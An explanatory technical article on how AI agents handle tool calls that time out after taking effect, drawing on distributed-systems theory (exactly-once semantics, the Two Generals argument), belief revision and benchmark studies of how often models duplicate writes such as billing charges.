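# When an AI agent's action is reported as failed but has taken effect

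## What can happen behind a timeout

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling software tools in a loop. The model outputs a request for an action, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as text for its next step. Some tools, such as a database search, only read information. Others have side effects, which are lasting changes in the outside world, such as charging a card, sending an email or starting a deployment.

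Most such calls cross a network, and the reply can get lost even though the action took effect, leaving the agent with an error message. If the agent repeats the action, a customer may pay twice; if it gives up, required work may stay undone. Engineers of distributed systems, in which several computers work together by exchanging messages, were writing about this problem by the early 1980s and have since developed remedies. Li (2026) observes in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that agents have the same problem but do not automatically have the remedies.

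The harness is the software between the model and its tools. It sends the model's tool calls, handles errors and controls what the model sees. GitHub Copilot CLI and Codex CLI, two command-line coding agents, are examples. Each tool on the other side of the network has a tool contract, which is whatever its provider promises about its behaviour, such as whether repeating a call is harmless or how soon a new record appears in searches.

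Suppose an agent must charge a customer $1,200 for an invoice and then email the customer a notice of the charge. It calls the billing tool, and thirty seconds later the harness returns a timeout. The agent can't tell from the timeout whether the charge went through. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents recover from faults, describes nearly the same case, in which a $1,200 subscription renewal goes through, the network drops the confirmation, and an ordinary retry loop charges the account again.

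### The path of one charge

The charge passes through seven stages on its way out and back, and it can fail at each of them.

1. The model outputs a tool call, a piece of text with the name of the billing tool, the customer, the invoice and the amount. If the text is malformed, the harness can reject it before anything leaves the machine.
2. The harness turns the text into a network request, opens a connection to the billing service and starts a timer. The connection may not open.
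3. The request travels to the service. It can get lost, wait in a queue, or arrive twice, since some transports send a message again when no acknowledgement of the first copy comes back.
4. The service checks the request and may refuse it, perhaps because the credentials are invalid.
5. The service carries out the charge. It can crash midway, or simply take longer than the timer allows.
6. The service commits the charge, which makes it lasting, and sends a reply. The connection can break before the reply arrives.
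7. The harness passes the reply to the model as text. Even here the harness can crash after receiving the reply and before saving it.

*Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, Leach's article for the payments company Stripe, lists three things that can go wrong: the connection fails at the start, the call fails while the server is working, or the call succeeds but the connection breaks before the client gets the response. The client can safely try again if it never connected, but it can't be sure a retry is safe if the connection broke midway through the exchange.

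A timeout gives even less information than a broken connection. In the example, the harness's own timer triggers it, and it shows only that thirty seconds passed without a reply. The billing service may be down or working normally but slowly.

The timeout does not stop the charge either. The Model Context Protocol is a common standard for connecting models to tools. Under the rules in its *Cancellation* (2026), a client should set a time limit on every request, then cancel the request and stop waiting when the limit passes. But the cancellation also has to cross the network, and it may arrive after the server has finished the work. The server may also ignore it if the request is one that it cannot cancel. The protocol's toolkit for the Ruby programming language does not forcibly end a tool's code, according to the toolkit's own *Cancellation* guide. A long-running tool has to check for itself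 whether the client has cancelled, and a billing tool that never checks will carry on and charge the card.

The standard also recommends that the client ignore any response that arrives after it has cancelled the request. This keeps stale replies from interfering with later steps. But if the confirmation of the $1,200 charge arrives in the thirty-first second, a client that follows the recommendation will discard the one message that would have shown that the charge went through.

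The model usually receives a line of text. According to Sah and colleagues, agent software typically either crashes on a tool error or pastes the error into the model's prompt, and leaves recovery to simple retry loops or the model's own reflection. "Request timed out" can result from a problem at almost any stage from the second to the sixth. The charge has an unknown outcome because the reply, or the lack of one, does not show whether it took effect.

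### Five states behind the same message

Li distinguishes five states in which a write request may really be, and built a simulated environment of six services, LIMBO, to produce them on purpose. LIMBO keeps an effect ledger, a complete record of the effects that really occurred, so that an experimenter can see afterwards what the agent could not. Applied to the invoice, the states are these:

| Hidden state | What happened to the charge | Correct next step, if the agent knew |
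|---|---|---|
| Never executed | The service did not charge the card and will not | Send the charge again, then email the notice |
| Executed, reply lost | The service charged $1,200 and the confirmation disappeared | Leave the charge alone and email the notice |
| Still in flight | The service has not charged the card yet, but will | Wait for the charge to go through, then email the notice |
| Partly executed | Some of the required changes took effect and others did not | Make only the missing changes, then email the notice |
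| Executed twice | The customer paid $2,400 in two charges | Refund one charge, then email the notice |

Resending the whole charge is right only in the first of the five states. A timeout looks the same in all five, so the agent cannot tell from the timeout alone which row applies.

The second state is called a lost acknowledgement. It is the simplest of the harmful cases because the action has already achieved what the task requires, and the agent can only go wrong by repeating it.

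A late commit happens when a request is still in flight at the timeout and takes effect after the caller has stopped waiting. In one version of LIMBO's late commit, the action takes effect 90 simulated seconds after the agent sends the request. In another, the delay varies from 40 seconds to two hours, with a median of about nine minutes. The action takes effect whatever the agent does in the meantime, so an agent that charges again during the delay ends up with two charges, even though none had gone through when it decided to retry.

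Partial execution can happen only when a request has more than one part. LIMBO produces it with a batch of database rows, where the service inserts the first half before the timeout. A billing tool could charge a card but fail to mark the invoice as paid, or bill only two of three customers on a list. Cancelling a request can have the same result if the server stops between steps. Retrying the whole request then duplicates the part that worked, while not retrying leaves the rest undone.

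A service can execute an action twice even if the agent never retries it. This can happen through redelivery, in which the network or a queue delivers one request twice. In LIMBO, the agent receives a success message when this fault occurs, so it has no error to react to. For the agent to see a timeout instead, the replies would also have to be lost. The refund in the table is a compensating transaction, a later action meant to counteract an earlier one, and it does not restore a clean record. Li still counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate because the customer was charged twice. The recovery Li lists for this fault is really a precaution: sending the first request with an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the service recognise a repeat.

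### At most once, at least once, exactly once

Oracle's *ONC+ RPC Developer's Guide* (2014) uses the term "call semantics" for what a client can assume about the execution of a remote procedure, in particular how many times it ran. Programmers have settled terms for the three usual answers.

- **At-most-once:** the action runs one time or not at all. The customer pays $1,200 or nothing.
- **At-least-once:** the action runs one or more times. The customer pays $1,200, or $2,400, or more.
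- **Exactly-once:** the required effect happens one time, neither missing nor duplicated.

*REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, says that a client can get at-most-once execution by making only one request and at-least-once execution by repeating the request until it receives a confirmation, but that exactly-once execution is harder. The at-most-once method works only if nothing along the way delivers the single request twice. Lecture slides from the University of Washington show that the meaning of an error depends on the guarantee. Under at-least-once, a failed call may have run several times. Under at-most-once, it may have run once. Under exactly-once, a call never returns a failure, because anything short of success would leave it unclear whether the call had run.

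An exactly-once guarantee applies to effects, not to the number of messages sent. Sah and colleagues distinguish the physical invocation (the request on the wire), the committed mutation (the durable change at the service) and the semantic effect (the outcome the task demanded). Sending two requests is harmless if only one charge results, but a double charge is a failure even if only one request was sent.

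These distinctions became pressing with the remote procedure call, which lets a program on one computer run a procedure on another as if it were local. *Remote Procedure Call*, Nelson's 1981 doctoral thesis, explains that a machine crash during a local call stops both the caller and the procedure, whereas in a remote call one side can crash while the other keeps running. The network can also split after the call has gone out and before the result has come back. The invoice example may be such a split.

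Nelson also explains how at-least-once calling produces duplicates. The remote machine finishes the work but crashes before the caller receives the result, so the caller sends the call again and the restarted machine repeats the work. The thesis also covers crashes of the caller, whose outstanding calls can go on executing elsewhere as "orphans". Nelson wanted recovery software to exterminate these before the caller repeated anything. A charge that is still being processed after its timeout is in much the same position, except that its caller is still running and may already be preparing the next request.

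How strong a guarantee is depends on which faults it covers. *Performing Remote Operations Efficiently on a Local Computer Network* (Spector, 1982) tabulates how many times an operation can run under different faults. If the network only loses packets, an at-least-once operation runs one or more times, but if the receiving computer can also crash, the operation may not run at all. Spector's strongest class of call runs exactly once despite lost packets and crashes on either side, but the receiving process must be able to restart from storage that survives failures. Even then, if the caller crashes and cannot recover its state, the operation runs once and the caller never gets the result.

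A working system followed at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, described in *Implementing Remote Procedure Calls* (Birrell and Nelson, 1984). It guaranteed at-most-once execution. If a call returned, the procedure had run exactly once, but if the caller got an exception, the procedure had run once or not at all, and "the user is not told which".

The system enforced the guarantee by labelling each call with an identifier. The sending machine retransmitted a packet until it received an acknowledgement, and the receiving machine kept a table of the latest call from each caller and discarded any packet that repeated an old one. This prevented the system's own retransmissions from running a call twice, but a programmer who saw an exception and made the call again could still repeat the work, because the second call carried a new identifier and was treated as new. An agent that makes a new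 tool call after a timeout can repeat the work in the same way.

Birrell and Nelson also left out the time limit that most communication packages of the day offered, because local procedure calls had none and they wanted remote calls to behave like local ones. Instead, the caller's machine sent periodic probes and kept waiting for as long as the other machine acknowledged them. An exception therefore meant a crash or a communication failure. A harness with a thirty-second limit never hangs, but it can leave an outcome unknown even when nothing has broken and the billing service is only slow.

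### Plain failures and false successes

Many errors make it clear that the action did not take effect. If the agent omits a required field, the billing service rejects the request and charges nothing, and the agent can add the field and try again. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* classes these as content errors, which have status codes in the 400s, such as 400 for a missing parameter and 401 for an invalid key. It treats network errors differently because restoring the connection does not show whether the original request succeeded. It also tells developers to treat a status of 500 as indeterminate because the operation may have had side effects.

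The status code alone doesn't reliably show whether an action took effect, though. Stripe's 409 can mean that an earlier request with the same idempotency key is still executing, so sending another request with a new key could start a second charge. In LIMBO, a 503 (service unavailable) always means that nothing ran, but Stripe lists 503 with 500 among its server errors. An agent can treat a 503 as proof that no money moved only if the tool contract guarantees it.

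The opposite problem is a tool that reports success when the action did not happen, or only half happened. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes both errors by separating the response channel, which carries what the agent sees, from the effect channel, through which the action changes the world. It calls a tool atomic if its response always reflects the change accurately. A tool that times out after completing a charge is not atomic, and neither is one that returns a status of 200, the ordinary code for success, when the service has applied only part of the work. An agent that believes a false report of success may email the customer about a charge that does not exist, and it has no particular reason to check because it received no error.

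## What an agent can conclude from a missing reply

When the harness reports that the $1,200 charge timed out, it is natural to read this as news that the charge failed. That doesn't follow, for reasons that fit into three premises:

1. The timeout shows only that thirty seconds passed without a reply.
2. A lost request, a lost reply and a slow service can each cause that silence, and only the lost request means that the charge failed.
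3. The agent receives the same line of text in all three cases.

The agent therefore can't tell from the text whether the customer has paid. The call failed in the sense that it produced no answer, but the charge may have gone through.

The argument fails where one of its premises is false. Thirty seconds of silence would prove that a charge had failed if the provider could guarantee that every request either produces a charge and a delivered confirmation within twenty seconds or never produces a charge. But a provider can make guarantees only about its own servers, and the confirmation also crosses networks that the provider does not run. The premise about identical text is false whenever the error carries more information, such as a report from the harness that it never connected.

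### The Two Generals argument

Sending more messages can't fix this. The service could confirm the charge, the agent could confirm the confirmation, and so on, but they would never reach a point where both were sure. Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber showed this in 1975 with a thought experiment about two groups of gangsters, which Jim Gray named the Two Generals Paradox in 1978.

Two generals are camped on opposite sides of a valley that the enemy occupies. If they attack together they win, but if one attacks alone his army dies. They have not agreed on a time, and they can communicate only by sending messengers through the valley, where the enemy may capture any messenger.

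General A sends the message "attack at nine" but can't tell whether it arrived, so A doesn't dare attack yet. General B receives it and sends a confirmation, but can't tell whether the confirmation arrived, and knows that A will hold back without it. If A receives the confirmation and sends an acknowledgement, A can't tell whether the acknowledgement arrived. However many messages they exchange, the sender of the last one doesn't know whether it was delivered.

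So far this shows only that one method fails. The proof covers every method:

1. Suppose some set of rules guarantees that the generals either both attack or both hold back, and that under these rules they sometimes attack. Of all the cases in which they attack, take one with the fewest delivered messages.
2. Let the enemy capture the last messenger who got through in that case, and any who set out later.
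3. The general who sent that messenger sees exactly what he saw before, so he still attacks.
4. The rules guarantee that the generals act together, so the other general attacks too.
5. The generals have now attacked with one fewer delivered message than the minimum, which is a contradiction unless the minimum was zero.
6. If it was zero, both generals attack without having heard anything from each other. But neither had a plan to attack before the messages began, so no such rules exist.

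Halpern and Moses explained the result in terms of knowledge in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* (1990). A fact is common knowledge if both generals know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. They proved that under any correct set of rules, whenever the generals attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. *Common knowledge revisited* recounts their further proof that when communication is not guaranteed, messages cannot make a fact common knowledge unless it would have been common knowledge without them. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* includes a theorem that even the delivery of a message cannot become common knowledge then.

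By this argument, the agent and the billing service cannot reach certainty that both share, and nothing can guarantee that their actions will match by a deadline. If the agent must email the notice by five o'clock when the service has charged the card, and must not email it otherwise, some pattern of lost messages will always lead to a charge without a notice or a notice without a charge.

Under this argument, the agent can still learn that the charge went through if one confirmation arrives. The service won't know that the agent knows, but it doesn't need to.

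The generals can also improve their odds by sending a hundred messengers with the same order, since at least one will almost certainly get through. Repeating the order is safe because a general who hears "attack at nine" forty times still attacks once, but a service that receives "charge $1,200" a hundred times may charge $120,000. If the service treats repeats as one request, the agent can keep resending until a confirmation arrives. As long as the network eventually delivers a request to the service and a confirmation back to the agent, the customer pays once and the agent learns that the charge went through.

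### Histories that look the same

Li calls two hidden states *observation-equivalent* for a response if the response is equally likely in both, written P(o | s) = P(o | s′), where o is the response and s and s′ are the states. Every query the agent makes before the effect becomes visible must also return the same result in both. For a timeout, a write that never ran, a write that ran but whose reply was lost, and a write that is still in flight are all observation-equivalent.

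After a timeout, an agent can't directly check whether a charge went through, so a recovery rule can't begin with "if the charge went through". The rule can require the agent to gather evidence, by reading, waiting or asking a person, or to choose an action that is safe in every state consistent with what the agent has observed.

Observation-equivalent states do no harm when the same next step suits them all. If the timed-out call was only meant to set the invoice's status to "approved", the agent can set it again. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, adds the condition that makes the uncertainty dangerous. Wang calls a tool *callable* if an agent can form a valid request to it, and *operable* if its interface also gives the agent enough to carry on safely when the result is uncertain. An interface creates *operational ambiguity* when there are two histories, h and h′, for which

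Γ(h) = Γ(h′) and A(h) ∩ A(h′) = ∅

Here Γ(h) is everything the agent can observe about history h through the interface, and A(h) is the set of next actions that are safe after h. The formula describes two histories that look identical to the agent but have no safe next action in common.

In the invoice example, let h be the history in which the request got lost and h′ the one in which the reply got lost. The agent should charge the card again after h and email the notice after h′, and neither step is safe in the other history.

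The definition depends on what counts as a next action. Looking up the charge and asking a person are both harmless in either history. If the sets include these actions, they overlap and the case no longer counts as ambiguous, even though neither action pays the invoice. Wang counts refusing or escalating as correct where the task's policy calls for it, but the formula is most useful when the sets contain only actions that move the task forward.

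An agent that repeats a charge after every timeout will be right whenever the original request got lost, but only by luck. To grade agents more fairly, *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) replays each decision in every hidden state consistent with what the agent saw. It counts a retry as justified only if an idempotency-key guarantee covers it or the agent has proof that the original never ran, so a blind retry is marked wrong even when it happens to work.

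### Two ways out

Wang's formula has two halves, and an interface can remove the ambiguity by making either of them false.

One remedy is to *distinguish the states*, so that Γ(h) ≠ Γ(h′). The billing provider could give every charge a reference number and let the agent look up its status. The agent could then tell the two histories apart and choose the action that fits what happened.

The other is to *stabilise the continuation*, so that A(h) and A(h′) share at least one action. If the service accepts an idempotency key, the agent can resend the request with the same key without knowing whether the first request succeeded. The second request charges the card if the first was lost and does nothing if the first succeeded.

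A guarded write, which takes effect only if some condition still holds, can serve the same purpose. "Charge this invoice only if it is unpaid" is safe to send whether or not the original request took effect, provided that the service checks and charges in one step. But if the original request is still in transit and carried no such condition, it will charge the card when it arrives, even if the guarded retry has already done so.

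Wang tested both remedies with three models: Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. The experiment changed only the interface, keeping the task, backend, fault and model fixed. When the reply was lost after the action had taken effect, an interface with guarantees such as idempotency reduced duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points compared with an older style of interface. When the tool's final report was wrong, giving agents a way to verify the outcome reduced their own incorrect final claims by 27.8 points, though the benefit varied considerably between models. Wang deliberately chose workloads that trigger the faults, so these figures measure how much each mechanism helps when its fault occurs, not how often the fault occurs.

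### A timeout among a thousand writes

If neither remedy is available, the agent can still estimate how likely each state is. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| What happens to the write | Out of 1,000 | Reply within thirty seconds? | Does the write take effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 990 | Yes | Yes |
| The request gets lost | 4 | No | No |
| The reply gets lost | 5 | No | Yes |
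| The service is slow | 1 | No | Yes, after the timeout |

Ten of the thousand writes end in a timeout. Five of those ten have already taken effect and one will later, so the chance that a timed-out write has taken effect or will do so is 60%.

This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, set the update out in two steps. The agent first predicts how likely each state is after its action. It then multiplies each prediction by the probability of its observation in that state and divides by the total, so that the results add up to one. For the lost reply this gives

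(0.005 × 1) ÷ (0.004 × 1 + 0.005 × 1 + 0.001 × 1 + 0.990 × 0) = 0.5

The lost request comes out at 0.4 and the slow service at 0.1.

A timeout is strong evidence of failure. In this example, it raises the chance that the write will never take effect from 0.4% to 40%. There is still a 60% chance that the write has taken effect or will, because writes here so rarely fail.

The timeout does not help the agent tell which of the three states produced it, because the states are observation equivalent. Each one is certain to produce a timeout, so their relative probabilities stay at 4 to 5 to 1.

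The 60% depends only on those proportions, not on the system's overall reliability. If every kind of fault became ten times rarer, the agent would see one timeout in a thousand writes instead of ten, but each timeout would still mean a 60% chance that the write had taken effect. A different mix of faults changes the figure much more. If the service is overloaded and 10 writes in a thousand are slow instead of 1, it rises to 15 in 19, or 79%. If a faulty router loses 24 requests in a thousand instead of 4, it falls to 6 in 30, or 20%. The time limit also matters. With the original mix, if the harness waited long enough to receive the slow write's reply, only nine writes would time out, and five of those, or 56%, would have taken effect.

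An agent in the middle of a task seldom has such counts. Its operator could collect them by comparing past timeouts with the provider's records, but they would only give an average, and the current rate may differ because faults tend to come in clusters. Even if the 60% is well-founded, the decision to retry also depends on how much harm each mistake does. At that rate, an agent that always retries causes six duplicate charges in every ten timeouts, and one that never retries leaves four charges undone.

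### Belief as a set, a ranking or a probability

Belief revision is the study of how an agent should change its beliefs when it gets new information. Researchers in this field have long worked on actions that do not turn out as the agent intended, often representing beliefs without probabilities.

The simplest way to represent an agent's beliefs is as the set of states it considers possible. *Belief Change with Uncertain Action Histories* (Hunter and Delgrande, 2015) starts from such sets. An action replaces each state in the set with the state that the action would produce from it. An observation is also a set, made up of the states it is evidence for. If the two sets overlap, the agent keeps only the states that are in both.

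After the timeout, as far as the agent knows, the charge may have failed, may have gone through, or may still be on the way. If the agent sends the charge again and receives a confirmation, the customer may have been charged once, charged twice, or charged once with another charge on the way. The confirmation fits all three possibilities because it is about the second request, so the agent still can't tell whether the customer will pay $1,200 or $2,400.

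A plain set of possible situations doesn't show which are more plausible, so some researchers add a ranking. Delgrande and Levesque, in *Belief Revision with Sensing and Fallible Actions* (2012), give each situation a whole number, with 0 for the most plausible. The agent believes whatever is true in all the situations ranked 0. It keeps the others in case later evidence rules those out.

In the main example, an agent doesn't know the colour of an object and tries to paint it red, but the painting fails without any sign that it has. The agent ranks the situations in which the painting worked at 0 and those in which nothing happened at 1, so it wrongly believes that the object is red. Then it looks and sees that the object is not red. The situation in which the object was some other colour and the painting failed moves to rank 0, and the agent now believes that its action failed.

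An agent that wrongly assumes its action took effect can still correct itself if it has kept open the possibility that the action failed. An agent that takes a timeout as proof of failure makes the opposite mistake when the action did take effect, and it has also ruled out the possibility it would need to consider to correct itself.

Delgrande and Levesque assume that looking always reveals the truth, but Hunter and Delgrande allow for mistaken observations. In one example, an agent believes that a lamp is on and flips the switch, but the lamp still appears to be on. The agent could conclude that the lamp was off to begin with, that the switch failed, or that it misperceived the lamp. The right conclusion depends on whether its weakest belief was about the lamp's initial state, the switch, or its own perception. An agent that looks up its charge and finds nothing must similarly choose between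 doubting that the charge went through and doubting the lookup result. *An Account of Intensional and Extensional Actions* (Claßen and Delgrande, 2021) also allows for sensors that sometimes give wrong results.

Rankings are easier to obtain than probabilities, but they can turn a small difference in likelihood into an unqualified belief. Hunter and Delgrande give a rule for converting probabilities into ranks. If the probabilities are written as fractions with a common denominator Q, a state with probability p/Q gets rank Q − p, except that the least probable state gets rank Q. In the thousand-writes example, the lost reply (5/10) gets rank 5, the lost request (4/10) gets rank 6 and the slow service (1/10) gets rank 10. Only the differences between ranks matter, so subtracting 5 from each gives the equivalent ranks 0, 1 and 5.

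An agent that believes whatever holds at rank 0 would now believe that the customer has paid, even though the chance of that is only 50%. If the counts for lost requests and lost replies were swapped, it would believe that the customer has not paid. The gap of only 1 between the top two ranks does show that the belief is weak. The plain set is the simplest way to correctly judge whether a blind retry is certain to be safe, because the retry is not certain to be safe if the set contains even one state in which the charge went through. To weigh a double charge against a missing one, the agent needs probabilities.

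Language models do not normally keep any of these representations explicitly. Chattopadhayay and Halder point out that a typical agent chooses its next action from the full text of its history. Two histories that justify the same probabilities can therefore lead it to different actions because one is longer or worded differently. Their remedy is a separate program that calculates the probabilities and gives the model only those. This improved results on two test problems, but it requires a model of how the environment behaves, including how often each fault occurs. An agent whose charge has timed out usually lacks that information.

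The wording of an error can affect whether an agent repeats an action that has already taken effect. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents just after a successful write to a database. In some runs they replaced the success message with an error stating that the operation had not taken effect, and then they let a model continue. In tasks where the write had added a row, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs after the false error, compared with 4% after the true success message. For GPT-5.5, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

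The error message in this experiment included a false claim that no data had changed, which a timeout doesn't include. A harness that rewrites "no reply after thirty seconds" as "the operation failed" adds the same kind of false claim, and the agent may act on it.

### Could a stronger model work out the answer?

Wang argues that a stronger model may be better at guessing from context whether the charge went through, but it can't guarantee the right action in two histories that look the same to it.

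Li's experiments directly check whether models can detect if a timed-out write took effect. LIMBO can run the same task in two worlds that differ only in whether it did. The error text is identical byte for byte, and the simulated clock advances by the same amount. If models could detect the difference, they would tend to act differently in the two worlds.

The agent's first action after the timeout was the same in 87% of 136 matched pairs of runs with different hidden states. Because models are somewhat random, Li also compared independent runs of the same world, where the first actions agreed in 82% of 272 pairs. The agents' first actions therefore agreed at least as often when the hidden state changed as when the same world was run twice.

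A second measure, total variation distance, gave the same result. It is 0 if every action is equally common in two sets of choices and 1 if the sets have no action in common. Between the matched worlds it was 0.07, the same as expected if the labels on the two worlds were shuffled at random.

LIMBO deliberately removes every clue, so this result mainly confirms that none remained. It does not measure how well a model would do with a real billing service, where the model might be able to work out what went wrong from the exact error text, the length of the delay or a run of earlier timeouts. A model that knew how a provider's service usually behaves could do better than one that did not.

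Without such clues, intelligence doesn't help. Suppose the agent must decide at once whether to charge again, and does so with probability p. It can't tell whether the first charge went through, so p is the same in both cases. The agent is right with probability p if the charge didn't go through and 1 − p if it did. If both cases are equally common, it is right half the time whatever p is. With the proportions from the thousand writes, it is right with probability 0.4p + 0.6(1 − p), which is highest, at 60%, when it never charges again.

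A more capable model can beat that figure only by getting more information or finding an action that is safe whether or not the original action took effect. Li's comparison covers only the first action after the timeout. That action can be a query, and its answer may differ between the two cases.

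## How retries duplicate an action, and how often agents do it

Software retries failed calls because most failures pass quickly. Ghadge (2024) calculates in *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems* that if a service fails one call in a hundred and the client retries each failed call once, only one call in ten thousand still fails. The calculation assumes that the two attempts fail independently, which is often untrue during an outage. It also leaves out the side effects of a repeat, such as a second $1,200 charge.

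According to AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns*, retrying is the most common recovery mechanism, and it can duplicate side effects unless the operation is idempotent. An idempotent operation has the same effect whether it runs once or many times.

### The layers that can repeat a call

The charge passes through several layers of software, and at least four of them can repeat it.

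The network library opens connections and sends requests. Many of these libraries retry by default, so a developer may not know that it happens.

The harness can also retry an action, as can any toolkit it uses to reach outside services. According to Composio's *Tool Execution Retries*, the company's toolkit stopped automatically retrying non-idempotent writes in version 0.16.0 for Python and 0.14.0 for TypeScript. This implies that earlier versions did retry them after timeouts and server errors. An agent using one of those versions could have charged a customer twice even though its model made only one call.

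Inngest's *Your agent just learned to spend money* explains that if a program restarts a failed run from the top, it calls the model again and repeats every tool call that had already succeeded, including charges. Inngest sells a workflow engine, which avoids most of this by running a task as a series of steps, saving the result of each finished step, and skipping those steps when it restarts the task after a crash. But tianpan.co's *Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself* points out that a machine can crash after a tool call succeeds and before the engine saves the result. The engine then sends the call again.

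Finally, the model can read the timeout and call the tool again. Engineers can switch off retries in the other layers, but according to tianpan.co's *The Idempotency Key Your Agent Never Sent* (2026), no infrastructure setting controls this one, because the model decides whether to retry as it generates text.

These retries multiply. Suppose the model calls the billing tool up to three times before giving up. The harness makes up to three attempts at each of those calls, and the network library sends up to three requests for each attempt by the harness. The billing service can then receive

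3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests

for one charge. Ghadge gets the same figure for a chain of four ordinary services in which each makes up to three attempts to call the next. If a workflow engine also runs the whole task up to three times, the maximum rises to 81.

The number of charges depends on what went wrong:

- If the billing service is down, all 27 requests fail and the customer pays nothing.
- If a single confirmation gets lost, the network library sends the request again and receives a normal reply. The customer pays twice, and neither the harness nor the model sees an error.
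- If the service takes forty seconds over every charge and the library stops waiting after thirty, all 27 requests time out and all 27 charges go through. The customer pays $32,400, unless a time limit in a higher layer ends the sequence first.

A brief fault therefore tends to cause one duplicate, in the lowest layer that retries. Higher layers add more duplicates only if the lower ones use up all their attempts.

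Stacked retries are also hard to notice. *Why retries are more dangerous than failures*, an engineer's account on DZone, describes a client that made three attempts, which looked reasonable. The network library under it also retried twice per attempt, as did the gateway to the servers. One user request became eighteen attempts, and the team discovered this only by adding measurements to every layer.

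Ghadge recommends letting only one or two layers retry and capping retries at a small share of traffic, such as 2%. The cap protects a struggling service from overload but doesn't prevent duplicate charges, because a single retry can cause one.

A harness can instead set a different rule for each kind of call. OpenClaw, an agent harness that works through chat apps, has a *Retry policy* under which it resends a Telegram text message only if Telegram refused it for exceeding a rate limit or if the connection provably never started. It does not resend the message after a timeout or a lost response. Its code for the version-control tool Git retries downloads but not uploads, since a connection can fail after the server has accepted an upload. On Discord, however, OpenClaw retries after timeouts and broken connections, so a message could appear twice unless Discord recognises the repeat.

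### A model's retry is a new call

When a program retries, it usually resends the saved request unchanged. A model instead generates a new call from a transcript that now includes the timeout. According to tianpan.co, the new call may reword an argument, reorder the fields, round a number differently or add a field. The first call might describe the $1,200 charge as "March invoice" and the second as "Payment for March invoice". A service that recognises repeats by comparing the contents of requests would treat these as two separate charges.

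One of five incidents in Schuchardt's *Every AI Agent Failure I've Debugged in 2026 was an Idempotency Problem* is of this kind. An ordering system could recognise a repeated order by its ID, but the agent's prompt told it to generate an order ID and did not tell it to reuse that ID. The agent made up a new ID on every retry, so the system could not recognise the repeats.

A model may also repeat a call on purpose, for example to try again after a valid result, or because the customer owes $1,200 on each of two invoices. The reason isn't always clear from the text of the call, so software that blocks every identical call would sometimes block a legitimate charge.

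A model may repeat a call partly because the call's text is in its context. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. It compared how likely each model was to write a tool call that was bound to fail, such as one missing a required argument, before and after the model saw that call fail. Among four possible calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 6% to 54%. When the models always picked their most likely next word, they reproduced the failed call exactly on 19% of items, up from 0% before the failure.

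To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. Most of the effect remained, and the presence of the call's text accounted for 83% of it. Telling the models not to repeat the call didn't help. Deleting the failed attempt from the transcript made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because the model was back in the situation that had produced the call. Replacing the call with a description of what went wrong eliminated exact repeats.

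These calls really had failed, so repeating them wasted time but duplicated nothing. The models were also far smaller than those companies usually use for payments. Still, a harness that copies a timed-out charge into the transcript word for word may make some models more likely to send the charge again.

A model can, however, look up the charge before deciding whether to retry, which simple retry code does not do. How often agents duplicate actions depends heavily on whether they check first.

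### How LIMBO counts duplicates

Li's simulated environment, LIMBO, has six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Agents carry out twelve kinds of task. In one, the agent bills two or three customers for an invoice and notifies the finance team. In another, it announces a software release on two platforms, opens a ticket and emails a summary. Each task specifies exactly what should exist at the end and closes with an instruction to perform every action exactly once.

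The services handle repeats differently. Billing and one social platform, Mastodon, accept idempotency keys. Some other actions are harmless to repeat, such as refunding a charge that the service has already refunded. But sending an email, opening a ticket or starting a deployment again creates a duplicate every time.

In each run, which Li calls an episode, LIMBO attaches a fault to one particular write, so every model encounters the same fault at the same point. Eight of its twelve fault modes hide what really happened. These include the timeouts, partial batches and double deliveries described earlier, and two faults that return a status of 500, one before the service has acted and the other after. The other four are plain failures, in which nothing ran: a brief outage, a lasting outage, a rate limit, and a request that the service rejects because a field has a new name.

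The agent can query most of the services, wait on a simulated clock, or ask a simulated human operator, who checks the truth and replies after fifteen simulated minutes. It finishes with a report that gives the overall status and lists any operations it is unsure about. A program then grades the episode from the effect ledger in two ways:

- Task success means that the required effects are in place at the end and the agent has not damaged anything else.
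- Exactly-once success also requires that no effect ever happened more often than it should have, even if the agent later undid the extra one.

Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models from five companies. Some experiments varied the harness, the tool contract or the recovery rules. In the 7,484 baseline episodes, each model worked in a plain tool-calling loop and decided for itself what to do after an error.

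### What agents do when the choice is theirs

The table gives Li's baseline results. The first column of figures combines three faults that an immediate query can resolve: a lost acknowledgement, a 500 status after the action took effect, and a partial batch.

| Model | Duplicates when a query can reveal the outcome | Duplicates after a late commit | Duplicates under redelivery | Exactly-once success, all faults |
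|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% | 79% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% | 77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% | 74% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% | 69% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% | 75% | 71% |
| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 43% | 70% | 75% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 84% | 85% | 51% |

Li classes the first six as frontier models. These models duplicated the write in only 0.5% of episodes after a lost acknowledgement, because they almost always checked whether the write had gone through before sending it again. MAI-Code 1.1 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini duplicated it in 18% of episodes. Li excludes GPT-4.1 from the combined figures because it completed only 87% of its planned episodes.

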